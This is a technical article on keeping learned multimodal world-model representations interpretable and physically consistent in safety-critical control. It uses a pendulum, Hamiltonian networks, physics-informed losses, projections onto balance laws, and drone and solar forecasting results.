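# Keeping learned multimodal representations interpretable and true to physics in safety-critical control

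## What a learned representation is and what it means for it to match the physics

A controller is a device or program that reads sensors and adjusts actuators to make a physical system behave as its operators want. A thermostat is one, and so is the software that shapes the magnetic field around a fusion plasma. Between sensing and acting, a controller usually has to estimate the system's condition. For most of the history of control engineering, people designed that step by hand. For an aircraft, an engineer chose position, velocity and orientation to describe its condition, and wrote down the equations linking those quantities to the instruments. In a growing number of robots and machines, a neural network instead takes in camera images, touch, magnetic signals or other measurements and computes a list of numbers, which all later steps rely on. Ordinary training does not guarantee that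 any of these numbers is a velocity, a mass or a temperature. This is a serious problem where a wrong action can wreck equipment or injure someone, and engineers disagree about how to deal with it.

### A pendulum and its control loop

Take a weight on a light rigid rod, with a motor at the pivot and a camera filming from the side. Two quantities settle what the rod will do next under a given torque: its angle θ, measured from hanging straight down, and its angular velocity θ̇, the rate at which the angle changes. Together they make up the *state*, the set of quantities that anyone would need in order to predict how the system evolves. If m is the mass of the weight, L the length of the rod, g the acceleration of gravity and u the motor's torque, then the angular acceleration is

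θ̈ = −(g/L) sin θ + u/(mL²).

(Simulators often store the angle as the pair cos θ and sin θ, because the angle itself jumps by a full turn when the rod passes the top and the pair does not.)

Control of the pendulum runs in a loop. The camera takes a picture, say fifty times a second. An estimator turns the pictures into values for θ and θ̇, the controller computes a torque from those values, the motor applies it, and the next picture shows the effect. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop for robots in general and stresses that each action changes both the surroundings and the observations available for the next decision. An error early in the loop therefore carries through to later steps. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The perception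 software misclassified the situation, and the planner began a pull-over manoeuvre when the car should have stayed where it was.

### A state that an engineer chose

The classical tool for the estimating step is the Kalman filter, which dates from 1960. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives its assumptions as two equations:

s(t+1) = A s(t) + B a(t) + w(t)

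o(t) = C s(t) + v(t)

Here s is the state, a the action, o the measurement, and w and v are random noise. The matrices A, B and C come from the engineer's knowledge of the system. The pendulum fits this form well for small swings, because sin θ is then nearly equal to θ. In that case s holds the angle and angular velocity, and o is the angle measured in the picture.

At each time step, the filter uses the first equation to predict the new state from its previous estimate, and increases its uncertainty to allow for the noise. It then shifts the estimate part of the way from the predicted angle towards the measured one, moving further if the prediction was uncertain and less far if the camera is noisy. The filter also corrects its velocity estimate, although the camera never measures velocity. Under the equations, a faster rod will have moved further by the next picture, so an angle ahead of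 the prediction is evidence of more speed. The controller then multiplies the estimate by a fixed set of gains to get the torque, as if the estimate were the true state. As Zhu notes, this combination of filter and controller is optimal for linear systems with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost.

The output is an angle in radians and an angular velocity in radians per second, each with an error bar, and an engineer can check the angle with a protractor. This form of output is what matters for the comparison with neural networks.

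### A state that a network learned

In a learned system, neural networks replace the state and equations that an engineer would write by hand. One network, the *encoder*, takes recent pictures and actions and computes a list of numbers z, the *latent state*. Another network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Together they form a *latent world model*. A planner can try many sequences of torques in this model and choose the one whose predicted final latent state is closest to that of a goal picture, such as one of the rod standing upright.

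Researchers usually train the two networks together. They take recorded sequences of pictures and torques, and adjust the networks until the predicted next latent state is close to the one the encoder computes from the actual next picture. A model that learns this way, by predicting in latent space instead of pixel by pixel, is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. This training can fail. In the extreme case, which Zhu describes, the encoder outputs the same constant for every picture, so the next latent state is perfectly predictable but contains no information. Developers therefore add something to the training to prevent this collapse. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which presents a JEPA trained directly on camera pixels, pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian distribution. Other designs require the latent state to contain enough information to reconstruct the picture.

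These additions keep information in the latent state but do not determine where it is stored. If the latent numbers are mixed reversibly and the predictor is changed to match, the forecasts can remain unchanged, so training does not determine which number, if any, represents the angle. Zhu therefore warns readers not to confuse z with the state of the world and assumes no one-to-one correspondence between them.

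Most real systems have other sensors besides a camera. The pendulum might also have a gyroscope on the rod and a meter for the motor current. Each kind of sensor data is a *modality*. Gao and colleagues distinguish three places where a system can combine, or fuse, its modalities. In early fusion, one network receives everything at its input. In intermediate fusion, each modality has its own encoder, and the encoders exchange features inside the model. In late fusion, each modality produces its own estimate, such as two separate values for the angular velocity, and a final component reconciles them. Late fusion keeps the separate estimates available for inspection, but it can combine only what those estimates retain. No fusion scheme can recover information that an encoder has discarded. Data from different modalities also arrive at different rates, with different delays and noise, so a gyroscope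 reading may describe a slightly later moment than the image paired with it.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether a model "understands" the pendulum may have any of four things in mind, and the answers can differ.

A quantity is *observable* if the sensor readings contain enough information to determine it, regardless of the network that processes them. One picture of the pendulum determines its angle but not its velocity, since the rod looks the same whether it is swinging left or right through that angle. Two pictures are enough to determine both. For example, angles of 0.10 and 0.12 radians measured 0.02 seconds apart give a velocity of about one radian per second. With the motor off, u is zero and m drops out of the equation of motion, so no amount of video of the free pendulum reveals its mass. Once the motor applies a known torque, the motion depends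 on m, and the pictures reveal it. Gao and colleagues make the same point about robots, which can give an object a small push to see how it responds to force.

A quantity is *decodable* if a simple separate predictor, called a probe, can recover it from the latent state of a model whose weights are fixed. The usual score is R², which is 1 when the probe is always right and 0 when it does no better than guessing the average. *LeWorldModel* reports results from linear and nonlinear probes as a measure of physical understanding. A poor score is ambiguous, however, because the latent state may contain the information in a form that the probe cannot recover. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) compares how well a physical parameter can be recovered from the raw observations with how well a linear probe recovers it from the latent state, and cautions that a gap between the two does not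 prove that the latent state has lost the information.

To test whether the model *uses* the quantity, we have to change it and see whether the forecast changes as physics predicts. Raising the angular velocity in the latent state by one radian per second should increase the forecast angle 0.02 seconds later by about 0.02 radians. If the forecast doesn't change, the model was not using the value the probe found. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, ran this kind of test on the energy of a pendulum. They trained a small network to predict the pendulum's next state, and a linear probe recovered the energy from its hidden layer with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced the hidden layer's value along the probe's energy direction with the value from a different swing and let the network finish its prediction. The change in the prediction correlated with the change in energy at −0.01,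 no better than for a random direction. When they trained a new output on the same frozen layer to predict the turning point of the swing, which depends directly on energy, the same replacement produced a correlation of 0.97.

The experiment clearly shows that a network can encode a readable quantity without using it, though the setup favoured that result. The network received the full state rather than images, so it already had the angle and velocity and didn't need the energy. Overwriting one direction can also miss copies of the same information elsewhere in the layer, as Liao and Cao acknowledge, but copies are unlikely to fully explain the result, since that same direction strongly affected the turning-point output. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) found the same gap between what can be read and what is used in learned models of fluids, and concludes that showing a quantity is used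 requires intervening on the latent state, not just probing it.

Last, do the predictions obey the law? A forecast is *physics-consistent* if it respects a stated physical law, whatever the inside of the model looks like. For a frictionless pendulum with the motor off, the energy

E = ½ mL²θ̇² + mgL(1 − cos θ)

has to stay constant, and anyone can check a forecast against that without opening the model. Passing the check is weaker than it sounds. A model of a pendulum with a rod twice as long conserves its own energy perfectly, and for small swings its period is still wrong by 41 percent. Nor does a readable energy guarantee a constant one: a probe may follow the energy faithfully while it creeps upwards through the forecast.

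### When a latent state matches the world

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, offer a definition that ties the latent state and its predictions to the real system at once. Let f(s, a) be the state that really follows when the system is in state s and the controller takes action a. Let r(s) be the latent state that the encoder computes when the system is in state s, and let f̂ be the learned predictor. The world model is *faithful* if

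1. f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and every action a, and
2. r(s) and r(s′) differ whenever s and s′ differ.

The first condition is that predicting the next latent state must give the same result as encoding the next physical state. Suppose a torque is applied to the rod when it is at 0.10 radians and moving at one radian per second. The encoder computes the current latent state, and the predictor computes the next one from it and the torque. This prediction must equal the latent state that the encoder computes from camera images taken after the real pendulum has moved under that torque. The second condition is that different physical states must have different latent states. This rules out the constant encoder, which trivially satisfies the first condition. It also rules out any encoder that takes a single image as input, because its output is the same whether the rod is swinging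 left or right through a given angle.

A faithful model can still be uninterpretable. Its latent state may thoroughly mix angle and velocity, as long as the mixing is reversible and the predictor updates the state correctly. A model is *grounded* if, in addition, the parts of its latent state correspond to physical quantities and change as those quantities do.

Faithfulness may also be too strict a standard. Zhu defines a weaker one, control sufficiency, under which the latent state need only support decisions as good as those that the full history of observations and actions would allow. For example, a device that only has to cut the motor above a certain speed can safely ignore the direction of the swing. But control sufficiency depends on the task, so it has to be checked again when the task changes, and in a plant with emergency procedures the task may change during an emergency. Gonzalez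 Laiz and Schneider deliberately chose the task-independent standard. They score the first condition with latent rollout consistency, and none of the models they tested solved its simple control tasks by modelling the dynamics faithfully.

### Why control is harder than forecasting

A controller's mistakes affect what the system does next, whereas a weather forecaster's mistakes do not change the weather. The controller's choices also take the system to states that may be missing from the recorded data.

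Suppose that every training film shows gentle swings near the bottom. A predictor that treats the pull of gravity as proportional to θ will have almost no error on those films. But it will predict a strong downward pull at the upright position, where the real pull is zero. A planner that relies on this predictor to bring the rod to rest at the top will choose a torque large enough to overcome the predicted pull, and the real rod will go past upright instead of stopping there as predicted.

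You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, put this into a bound. Write D(p) for the true cost of a plan p and D̂(p) for the cost that the model predicts. The planner executes the plan p̂ with the lowest predicted cost, while p* is the plan that would really have been best. Then

D(p̂) − D(p*) ≤ 2 × the largest value of |D̂(p) − D(p)| over all the plans considered.

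The bound holds because, at worst, the model understates the cost of the chosen plan by the largest error and overstates the cost of the best plan by the same amount. If no predicted cost is off by more than 0.1, the chosen plan has a true cost at most 0.2 above that of the best plan. But the largest error is taken over all candidate plans, including those that leave the recorded data. The average error on the data does not limit it, because a model can be perfect on every recorded state and arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. Searching for a low-cost plan makes this worse, since the search favours plans whose cost the model understates. In the planning experiments of You and colleagues, one-step prediction error did not distinguish training runs whose success rates differed by up to fourteen percentage points.

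Other work on planning has found the same problem. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes planners that drive a model into regions of latent space that training rarely or never covered, where small errors accumulate step by step. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) reports that planners on publicly released models can settle on plans that exploit the model's errors, and that the models cannot detect such plans. A common partial remedy is to carry out only the first action of the plan, take a new image, and plan again. This corrects many small errors but helps little when the first action is the one that causes damage.

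### Known unknowns and missing variables

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, draw a distinction that the pendulum's mass illustrates. An engineer who is unsure of the mass can add m to the state variables. The filter then starts with a wide error bar on m and narrows it as soon as the motor begins to push. The mass is a *known unknown* because its value is unknown, but the state includes it and the filter tracks its uncertainty.

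Suppose a network learned its latent state from recordings that all used the same weight. Representing mass would not have reduced the prediction error, so the latent state may have no variable for it. If someone then fits a weight twice as heavy, each torque has half its former effect and the forecasts are wrong by that factor, but no error bar widens because there is no mass variable whose uncertainty could grow. Kim and colleagues call this an unknown unknown. Their own examples involve quantities that the sensors do not reveal, such as the temperature of wax that a robot heats under an ordinary colour camera.

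Engineers forget variables too, and a hand-written model that treats the mass as a constant fails in the same way. But a colleague can find that mistake by reading the model's list of variables, while a latent state comes with no such list.

### Five positions

Engineers and researchers take five different approaches. The first builds physical laws into the model through its inputs, architecture or training loss, the three categories used in *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues, 2026), but the model may then be unable to represent behaviour outside those laws. The second ties chosen latent variables to named quantities, so that one number always represents the angle. The third lets training run freely and examines the finished model with probes and interventions. The fourth accepts an opaque latent state and adds a safety filter that checks each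 proposed action before it reaches the actuators and replaces any that would lead to an unsafe state. The fifth and strictest allows only equations that a person can read in the control loop, such as a short formula for the torque in terms of θ and θ̇.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. If training a model to predict accurately also taught it the correct physics, there would be little reason to build the laws in by hand. Inspecting a model is more useful if the model uses the quantities that probes can read from it, and less useful if extra sensors only add readable quantities that it ignores. The record of learned models on real fusion machines is evidence about how much opacity a plant can tolerate. It also matters whether the operators on shift can check anything the model reports. Until that is known, a readable latent state may be useful only to the people who built the model.

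## Building physical laws into the model

One reason to build physical laws into a model is that data is scarce. Recordings from robots are expensive to collect, as Piccinini and colleagues note, and a dexterous robot hand can have more than twenty independent ways of moving, so most combinations will never be recorded. Physical laws also hold in the situations that the recordings miss. For example, a frictionless pendulum conserves energy at the top of its circle as well as at the bottom. If a network's architecture enforces energy conservation, its forecasts obey the law at the top even when every training video showed gentle swings near the bottom. A network that learned the law from examples follows it only approximately, and it is hard to tell how far from those examples the approximation holds.

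A physical law built into a model's architecture, or into a fixed step that prepares its inputs, still applies when the trained model runs. If the law is only a term in the training loss, nothing prevents the trained model from violating it. In Piccinini and colleagues' survey of work up to August 2026, the largest share of robotics research builds physics into the architecture.

### One energy function inside the network

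The best-known architecture of this kind comes from Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. It uses William Hamilton's nineteenth-century reformulation of mechanics, which describes a system by its position q, its momentum p (mass times velocity) and a single function H(q, p). For most mechanical systems this function, the Hamiltonian, is the total energy. The motion follows from its slopes:

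dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

To see how H itself changes along the motion, apply the chain rule and substitute these two equations:

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt) = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

Under Hamilton's equations, the rate of change of H is the sum of two products that cancel for any function H. So if a network outputs a single number Ĥ, and these equations turn the slopes of Ĥ into forecasts, the forecasts conserve Ĥ for any setting of the weights, even before training. Ĥ drifts only because of numerical error in the time-stepping.

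The first system that Greydanus and colleagues tested was a frictionless mass on a spring, with mass and stiffness both equal to 1. Its energy is H = ½q² + ½p², where q is displacement and p is momentum. If the mass is released from rest at q = 1, then p = 0 and H = 0.5. At that moment, Hamilton's equations give dq/dt = 0, because the mass is not moving yet, and dp/dt = −1, because the spring is pulling it back. A quarter of a cycle later, after about 1.57 time units, the mass passes through q = 0 with p = −1, and H is again 0.5.

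Now suppose that an ordinary network, which outputs the two rates directly, has learned dp/dt = −q − 0.02p. The extra term is too small to distinguish from the measurement noise, but it acts as friction. It drains energy at an average rate of 2 percent per time unit, so after eight cycles the simulated mass has lost about 63 percent of its energy. A Hamiltonian network cannot make this mistake, because no function H has slopes that would produce the friction term.

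To train their network, Greydanus and colleagues computed the slopes of its output by automatic differentiation and penalised the gap between those slopes and the measured rates of change:

loss = ‖∂Ĥ/∂p − dq/dt‖ + ‖∂Ĥ/∂q + dp/dt‖.

The researchers trained a Hamiltonian network and an ordinary network of the same size on 25 noisy trajectories of 30 points each. The two fitted individual points about equally well. When the researchers ran both forward in time, the ordinary network's predicted path for the mass spiralled inwards, as if friction were slowing it, while the Hamiltonian network's stayed close to the true orbit.

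The quantity that the network conserves is only analogous to energy. The loss contains only the slopes of Ĥ, so adding 7 to Ĥ everywhere changes nothing. *Separable Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Khoo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) removes this freedom by fixing the value at one chosen point. Errors in the slopes, however, do affect the predictions. Suppose the network learns a spring that is 10 percent too stiff, Ĥ = 0.55q² + 0.5p². In the predicted motion of a mass released at q = 1, Ĥ stays at 0.55, so an engineer monitoring it would see no sign of the error. The true energy meanwhile swings between 0.50 and 0.55 twice in every cycle, and the period is about 5 percent too short.

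A Hamiltonian network can also predict how a latent state changes. Greydanus and colleagues used an encoder to turn pairs of consecutive images of a simulated pendulum into two numbers, which the network treated as position and momentum. An extra loss term pushed the second number towards the rate of change of the first. The forecasts stayed close to the truth for hundreds of frames, while an ordinary network's forecasts soon lost energy. However, the training did not require the first number to be the angle in radians, and the films showed only swings of up to 30 degrees with the motor off.

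### The equation as a penalty

A physics-informed loss leaves the architecture alone and adds the equation of motion to the quantity that training minimises. For the pendulum, let a network output the angle θ̂(t) at any time t. With N measured angles θᵢ, and M further times sⱼ at which nobody measured anything,

loss = (1/N) Σ (θ̂(tᵢ) − θᵢ)² + λ (1/M) Σ (θ̂″(sⱼ) + (g/L) sin θ̂(sⱼ) − u(sⱼ)/(mL²))².

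The first sum is the data term. The bracket in the second sum is the residual, which is zero wherever the curve obeys the equation of motion, and λ sets the residual's weight. The method is popular because it needs no measurements for the second sum and works with almost any network and any equation, including the partial differential equations of heat and fluid flow.

Training can fail in several ways, one of which is that it may get stuck on a wrong curve that violates the physical equation only briefly. For example, a pendulum hanging at rest obeys its equation exactly. If all the measurements come from the first second of a twenty-second window, a network can fit them, bring the curve to rest over the next half second, and leave it there. The residual is then large only during the half second of false braking, about 2.5 percent of the window.

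λ is also hard to choose. The two sums have different units, and the second derivative in the residual magnifies rapid errors. A ripple of 0.01 radians that oscillates at 30 radians per second adds up to 9 radians per second squared to the residual, which is nearly the maximum angular acceleration from gravity if g/L is 10. Training nearly ignores the measurements if λ is too large and ignores the equation if it is too small. Khoo and colleagues found a mild form of this trade-off with their own penalty. Increasing its weight generally lowered the error in the predicted rates of change but lengthened training, and they warn that it can take emphasis away from the other terms.

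A small residual also does not guarantee a small error. Near the upright position, where someone would want a controller to balance the rod, gravity pushes the rod away from the vertical. With g/L at 10, the equation there is roughly θ̈ = 10θ. A curve that starts upright and violates this equation by a constant 0.01 radians per second squared is off by 0.28 radians, or 16 degrees, after two seconds.

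Researchers have since developed training schemes that adjust λ automatically. Other schemes begin with a short time window or an easy version of the equation, then lengthen the window or make the equation harder in steps, so that the curve has to follow the early motion before it can settle anywhere. These methods make training more likely to find a curve that obeys the equation, but they don't guarantee that the model will obey the law in use, so many designers prefer to build the law into the architecture or enforce it at the output.

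### Forcing a balance to hold

When the law is a linear balance, enforcing it at the output takes one formula. Write the balance as Ay = b, where y is the list of predicted quantities. The network produces a list ŷ that usually misses the balance slightly, and a fixed last step replaces it with the nearest list that satisfies it:

y = ŷ − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Aŷ − b).

The last bracket is the imbalance, and the factor in front of it spreads the correction over the quantities.

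When a pipe in a cooling circuit splits into two branches, the inflow y₁ must equal the sum of the outflows y₂ and y₃. This gives the constraint y₁ − y₂ − y₃ = 0, so A is the row (1, −1, −1) and b is zero. If the network predicts an inflow of 10.0 kilograms per second and outflows of 6.2 and 4.4, the imbalance is −0.6. Since AAᵀ is 3, the formula moves each flow by 0.2, giving an inflow of 10.2 and outflows of 6.0 and 4.2. If the true flows were 10.0, 5.8 and 4.2, the correction reduces the sum of squared errors from 0.20 to 0.08, although the inflow, which was correct, is now 0.2 too high. A weighted version of the formula moves uncertain quantities further than reliable ones.

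Sun, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *PhyMo* that such a projection never increases the total squared error if the equations are correct and the states that satisfy them form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two permitted states is also permitted. Linear balances meet the convexity condition, but energy conservation does not. For example, the mass on its spring has energy 0.5 when it is at rest at either q = 1 or q = −1, but the average of those two states is a mass at rest at q = 0 with no energy. The proof does not cover laws of this kind, so designers need other methods for them.

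### What made the Hamiltonian networks accurate

All three mechanisms can make a forecast obey a law, at least approximately, but it is harder to establish whether the law is what makes the forecast accurate. A Hamiltonian network trained on videos of a pendulum swinging gently could learn a gravitational pull proportional to θ, which is badly wrong near the top, and it would conserve the corresponding energy exactly at every angle. The conservation guarantee extends to states without data, but it applies only to whatever energy function the network has learned.

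In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) examined which assumption makes these networks accurate. The candidates included energy conservation, symplecticity and the less celebrated second-order structure. Symplecticity is a geometric property of Hamiltonian motion which means, roughly, that a cloud of nearby starting states keeps its volume as it moves. Second-order structure is the assumption that position changes only through velocity, so forces act directly only on velocity. The researchers tested each model on simulated chains of pendulums and of springs, scoring forecasts twenty times as long as the stretches used in training.

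Energy conservation did not explain the Hamiltonian networks' advantage. For a given forecast error, Hamiltonian and ordinary networks violated the true energy by about the same amount, and the violation grew steadily with time in both. Hamiltonian networks can still violate it because their training loss matches the slopes of Ĥ, and small errors in slope can add up to a large error in energy between one part of the state space and another. To test symplecticity, Gruver and colleagues penalized an ordinary network for departing from Hamiltonian structure. The forecasts did not consistently improve, and in some systems the networks that kept closer to the structure made worse forecasts.

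Second-order structure did help. Fixing dq/dt = v in an ordinary network, so that it learned only the acceleration, brought its accuracy much closer to that of the Hamiltonian networks, and for many systems the two matched. A gap remained for chains of pendulums described by their joint angles, where the formula for the energy is much simpler than the formula for the acceleration and therefore easier to learn.

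This result supports building physical structure into the model, but it suggests that the gain in accuracy came mainly from relating velocity to position, and that energy conservation contributed little. Velocity is the rate of change of position even with friction, a motor or a collision, so a designer who has measured both quantities can build in that relation with little risk. Assuming that a machine conserves energy is a much stronger claim.

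Other assumptions about the form of the energy can help. Khoo and colleagues assumed that the energy is the sum of one part that depends on position and another that depends on momentum. They tried building this assumption into the architecture, by computing the two parts with separate networks; into the loss, by penalizing the mixing of position and momentum; and into the data, by using the assumption to derive new data points from existing measurements. For the mass on its spring, the state q = 1, p = 0 has the rates dq/dt = 0 and dp/dt = −1, and the state q = 0, p = 1 has the rates dq/dt = 1 and dp/dt = 0. Under the assumption, dq/dt depends only on p and dp/dt only on q, so the unmeasured state q = 1, p = 1 must have the rates dq/dt = 1 and dp/dt = −1, which is correct. Khoo and colleagues report that their models learned the energy and the motion more accurately than the plain Hamiltonian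 network. The assumption fails for many robot arms, whose kinetic energy depends on the joint angles as well as on the momenta.

Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026) point out in *Improving Hamiltonian Learning Through Local Energy Decomposition* that a model can preserve Hamiltonian structure and still learn an inaccurate energy function. Neural networks tend to learn smooth variation first and fine detail late, and taking the slope of the energy to get forces magnifies the missing detail. They showed this on a simulated chain of eight masses joined by nonlinear springs, adding a ripple (a/k)(1 − cos ks) to the energy of each spring, where s is the stretch. The force from the ripple is a sin ks, so raising k makes the ripple in the energy shallower without weakening the force. With a set to 0.5, a standard Hamiltonian network began to miss the added force at about k = 3. Their model, LM-HNN,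 recovered it almost completely up to k = 6, where the ripple in the energy is only 0.17 high.

LM-HNN computes the kinetic and potential energies separately. For systems like the chain, the kinetic energy has the fixed form ½p²/m, and the network learns only the masses. The potential energy is a sum of outputs from small networks, which are reused along the whole chain and each take only a few neighbouring springs as input. Removing the restriction to neighbours raised the forecast error on the chain from 0.0049 to 0.055, and merging the kinetic and potential parts raised it to 0.038. Both simplified versions still conserved their learned energy by construction, so conservation cannot explain the difference in error.

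The most direct test of the case for built-in laws comes from Li and colleagues, who trained models of a pendulum on energies up to 4 and tested them at 6 and 8. On their error measure, a forecast no better than the average position scores about 1. The standard Hamiltonian network's error was 0.000027 within the training range and 1.3 beyond it, even though it conserved its learned energy in both. LM-HNN's error beyond the range was 0.000000027. The researchers attribute this to its fixed formula for kinetic energy. A pendulum with more energy turns faster, and the formula, which is quadratic in momentum, stays correct at any speed, while the standard network had to extrapolate. The gap was smaller on the chain, where higher energies also stretch the springs further than in training, with an error of 0.065 for LM-HNN and 1.8 for the standard network.

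The results for LM-HNN come from simulated systems with no friction and no actuator, and the model received the full state. Li and colleagues list all of these as limitations. They are severe for control, because a controller cannot act on a system without an actuator.

### Friction, motors and leaks

Greydanus and colleagues had already tested their network on data from a real pendulum that gradually lost energy to friction. The network predicted that the energy would stay roughly constant, which they called a fundamental limitation of the design. In a controller, the harm from this error depends on the task. A planner that uses a frictionless model to swing the pendulum up will supply just enough energy to reach the top in the model, so the real pendulum will stop short. If the task is to stop the pendulum, the same model errs on the cautious side, because the real pendulum slows down sooner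 than predicted.

The usual repair is the port-Hamiltonian form, in which a port is a place where energy enters or leaves the system. For a single moving mass it adds friction with coefficient c, and a motor force u, to the second of Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q − c ∂H/∂p + u, with c ≥ 0.

The slope ∂H/∂p is the velocity, and repeating the earlier calculation gives

dH/dt = −c (∂H/∂p)² + u ∂H/∂p.

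The first term is the rate at which friction removes energy, and the second is the power the motor supplies. With c = 0.1 and a velocity of 1, friction removes 0.1 units of energy per unit of time, and a motor force of 0.1 supplies exactly that much.

A network can learn the energy H, the friction c and the motor gain together, provided the architecture keeps c from turning negative. With the motor off, the forecast energy may then fall but cannot rise, so the model cannot forecast a machine speeding up by itself. However, the data must now determine more quantities. For instance, a wheel turning at a steady speed gives the same recording with a friction of 0.1 and a motor gain of 1 as with a friction of 0.2 and a motor gain of 2. The two models' forecasts differ as soon as the controller changes the torque.

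Gruver and colleagues tested how much of this built-in physics is necessary. On pendulums with drag, the plain Hamiltonian network fitted the data poorly. A Hamiltonian network with an added force term did well, and an ordinary network with second-order structure nearly matched it with far fewer parameters and much less computation. They also tested the networks on robots simulated in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. These robots' feet strike the ground and their motors run constantly. The Hamiltonian networks did worse than unconstrained ones on every robot they tried. The built-in assumption made it hard to fit even the training data, so more data would probably not have helped. The network with second-order structure performed much better than both.

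A poor fit shows the designer that something is wrong, but projection onto a balance law can hide the problem. Suppose the cooling pipe leaks, so that 10.0 kilograms per second flow in and only 5.5 and 3.5 flow out, and the network predicts all three flows correctly. The formula treats the missing kilogram per second as an error, so it lowers the inflow to 9.67 and raises the outflows to 5.83 and 3.83 to make them balance. All three numbers are now wrong, and the only sign of the leak is gone. A simple remedy is to record the imbalance before the projection removes it and raise an alarm when it grows, but designers have to build this in.

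Another option is to keep the equations that engineers trust and train a network to learn only what they leave out, an approach used in one model for ramping down fusion plasmas. This works well if the missing part is small or the data cover it. Where the data do not cover it, the learned correction is as unreliable as any other network, although the trusted equations still hold.

### A solar forecaster and a drone

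Most published designs put physics in only one place, and Piccinini and colleagues find limited systematic comparison of the different places to put it. They also see a remaining trade-off, since stronger built-in physics can improve generalisation and interpretability but may reduce flexibility. Two models from 2026 illustrate the extent of the available evidence.

Sun and colleagues' PhyMo system combines images with physical measurements such as radiation, wind, temperature and moisture, which it treats as a separate modality. In the first stage of training, an encoder receives the measurements together with tokens that represent parts of the governing equations, such as time or spatial derivatives. A decoder reconstructs the fields from the resulting latent state, and a residual penalty pushes the reconstruction to satisfy the equations. The second stage aligns this latent state with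 that of an image encoder, so that the representations of an image and the measurements taken at the same moment are close together. In the last stage, small networks make forecasts from the combined latent state.

On a Stanford University data set of sky images and solar power output, PhyMo reached an R² of 0.848, compared with 0.829 without the physical measurements and 0.835 without the images. It ranked first on four of the five data sets that Sun and colleagues used and second on the fifth, which concerns the speed of a self-driving car. The gain from combining the modalities is modest but appears real. The contribution of the equations is unknown because removing the physical modality removes both the measurements and the equations. Sun and colleagues did not report a version that keeps the measurements and drops only the residual penalty.

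Their proof about projection does not fill this gap, because PhyMo adds a penalty during training instead of projecting its output, and the proof assumes that the equations are correct. Sun and colleagues suggest a diffusion equation for solar irradiance, but it can only roughly describe sunlight at the ground when clouds are passing. The forecasts were least accurate on cloudy days with abrupt changes.

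The drone model allows a clearer comparison. Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkyJEPA*, trained a JEPA on 20,000 simulated flights of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The encoder receives half a second of estimated positions, velocities, orientations and motor forces, and no camera images. After training the latent model they froze it and added a readout that turns predicted latent states into physical ones. One version of the readout is a small unconstrained network. In the other, the network outputs only corrections to the acceleration, and fixed equations do the rest:

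new position = position + velocity × Δt

new velocity = velocity + (thrust/mass − gravity + learned correction) × Δt.

Similar fixed equations turn the drone's rate of rotation into its orientation. The table gives the average errors in forecasts on simulated flights.

| Model | Position error (m) | Orientation error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction of the next state | 8.80 | 53.4 |
| Direct prediction with a physics penalty | 7.12 | 49.1 |
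| Latent model trained by reconstruction, free readout | 6.82 | 45.2 |
| Latent model trained by reconstruction, fixed equations in the readout | 1.53 | 5.28 |
| JEPA, free readout | 5.56 | 40.2 |
| JEPA, fixed equations in the readout | 1.43 | 4.71 |

The physics penalty reduced the position error by 19 percent, while the fixed equations reduced it by 74 percent in the JEPA. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the penalty was added to a different kind of model and the fixed equations also start from the known current state. Still, the gap is large, and it agrees with Gruver and colleagues' findings because the first fixed equation is second-order structure. With the equations in place, the latent model's training method made little difference. All six models include a learned component, so the table doesn't show how much the latent state adds to the fixed equations alone.

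Rao and colleagues then flew a real 1.3-kilogram drone outdoors with the JEPA and the fixed equations, without further training. On a circular course, the average position error was 0.24 metres, against 0.36 for direct prediction with the physics penalty and 0.39 without it. On the fastest course, at up to 7.2 metres per second, the errors were 0.45, 0.56 and 0.61 metres, in the same order. The differences are much smaller than in the long forecasts, probably because the controller remeasures the state and replans at every step. With a 300-gram payload on a circular course, the error was 0.46 metres, against 0.60 and 0.62. Rao and colleagues say that training had not covered this condition, although the simulated drones had varied in mass by up to half.

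They count interpretability among the model's strengths, and its forecasts do come as positions in metres and velocities in metres per second that agree with each other. But the readout ensures that agreement whatever the latent numbers represent. An engineer trying to find out which of those numbers, if any, responds to the payload would have no more information than with an ordinary JEPA.

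## Tying internal variables to named physical quantities

A model can obey a physical law without having a variable for temperature, but some uses of a model require one. If a plant's coolant has to stay below 320 degrees, a monitor can check a forecast against the limit only when some variable in the forecast is the coolant temperature. A verification tool also needs named quantities in the properties it proves, and an operator who doubts the model wants a number to compare with a gauge. In *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024) give the example of a monitor that can stop a car from entering an occupied lane if the predicted states translate into positions and velocities. They argue that predicting the camera image is not enough, because two nearly identical images can belong to very different physical states.

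### Why training alone does not supply the names

Take the pendulum with its motor off, swinging gently, with g/L equal to 10 and a picture every 0.02 seconds. Writing v for the angular velocity, one step of the motion is roughly

θ′ = θ + 0.02v

v′ = v − 0.2θ.

Now suppose that an encoder outputs the sum and the difference, z₁ = θ + v and z₂ = θ − v. Substituting these into the two equations gives the matching rule for the latent state:

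z₁′ = 0.91z₁ − 0.11z₂

z₂′ = 0.11z₁ + 1.09z₂.

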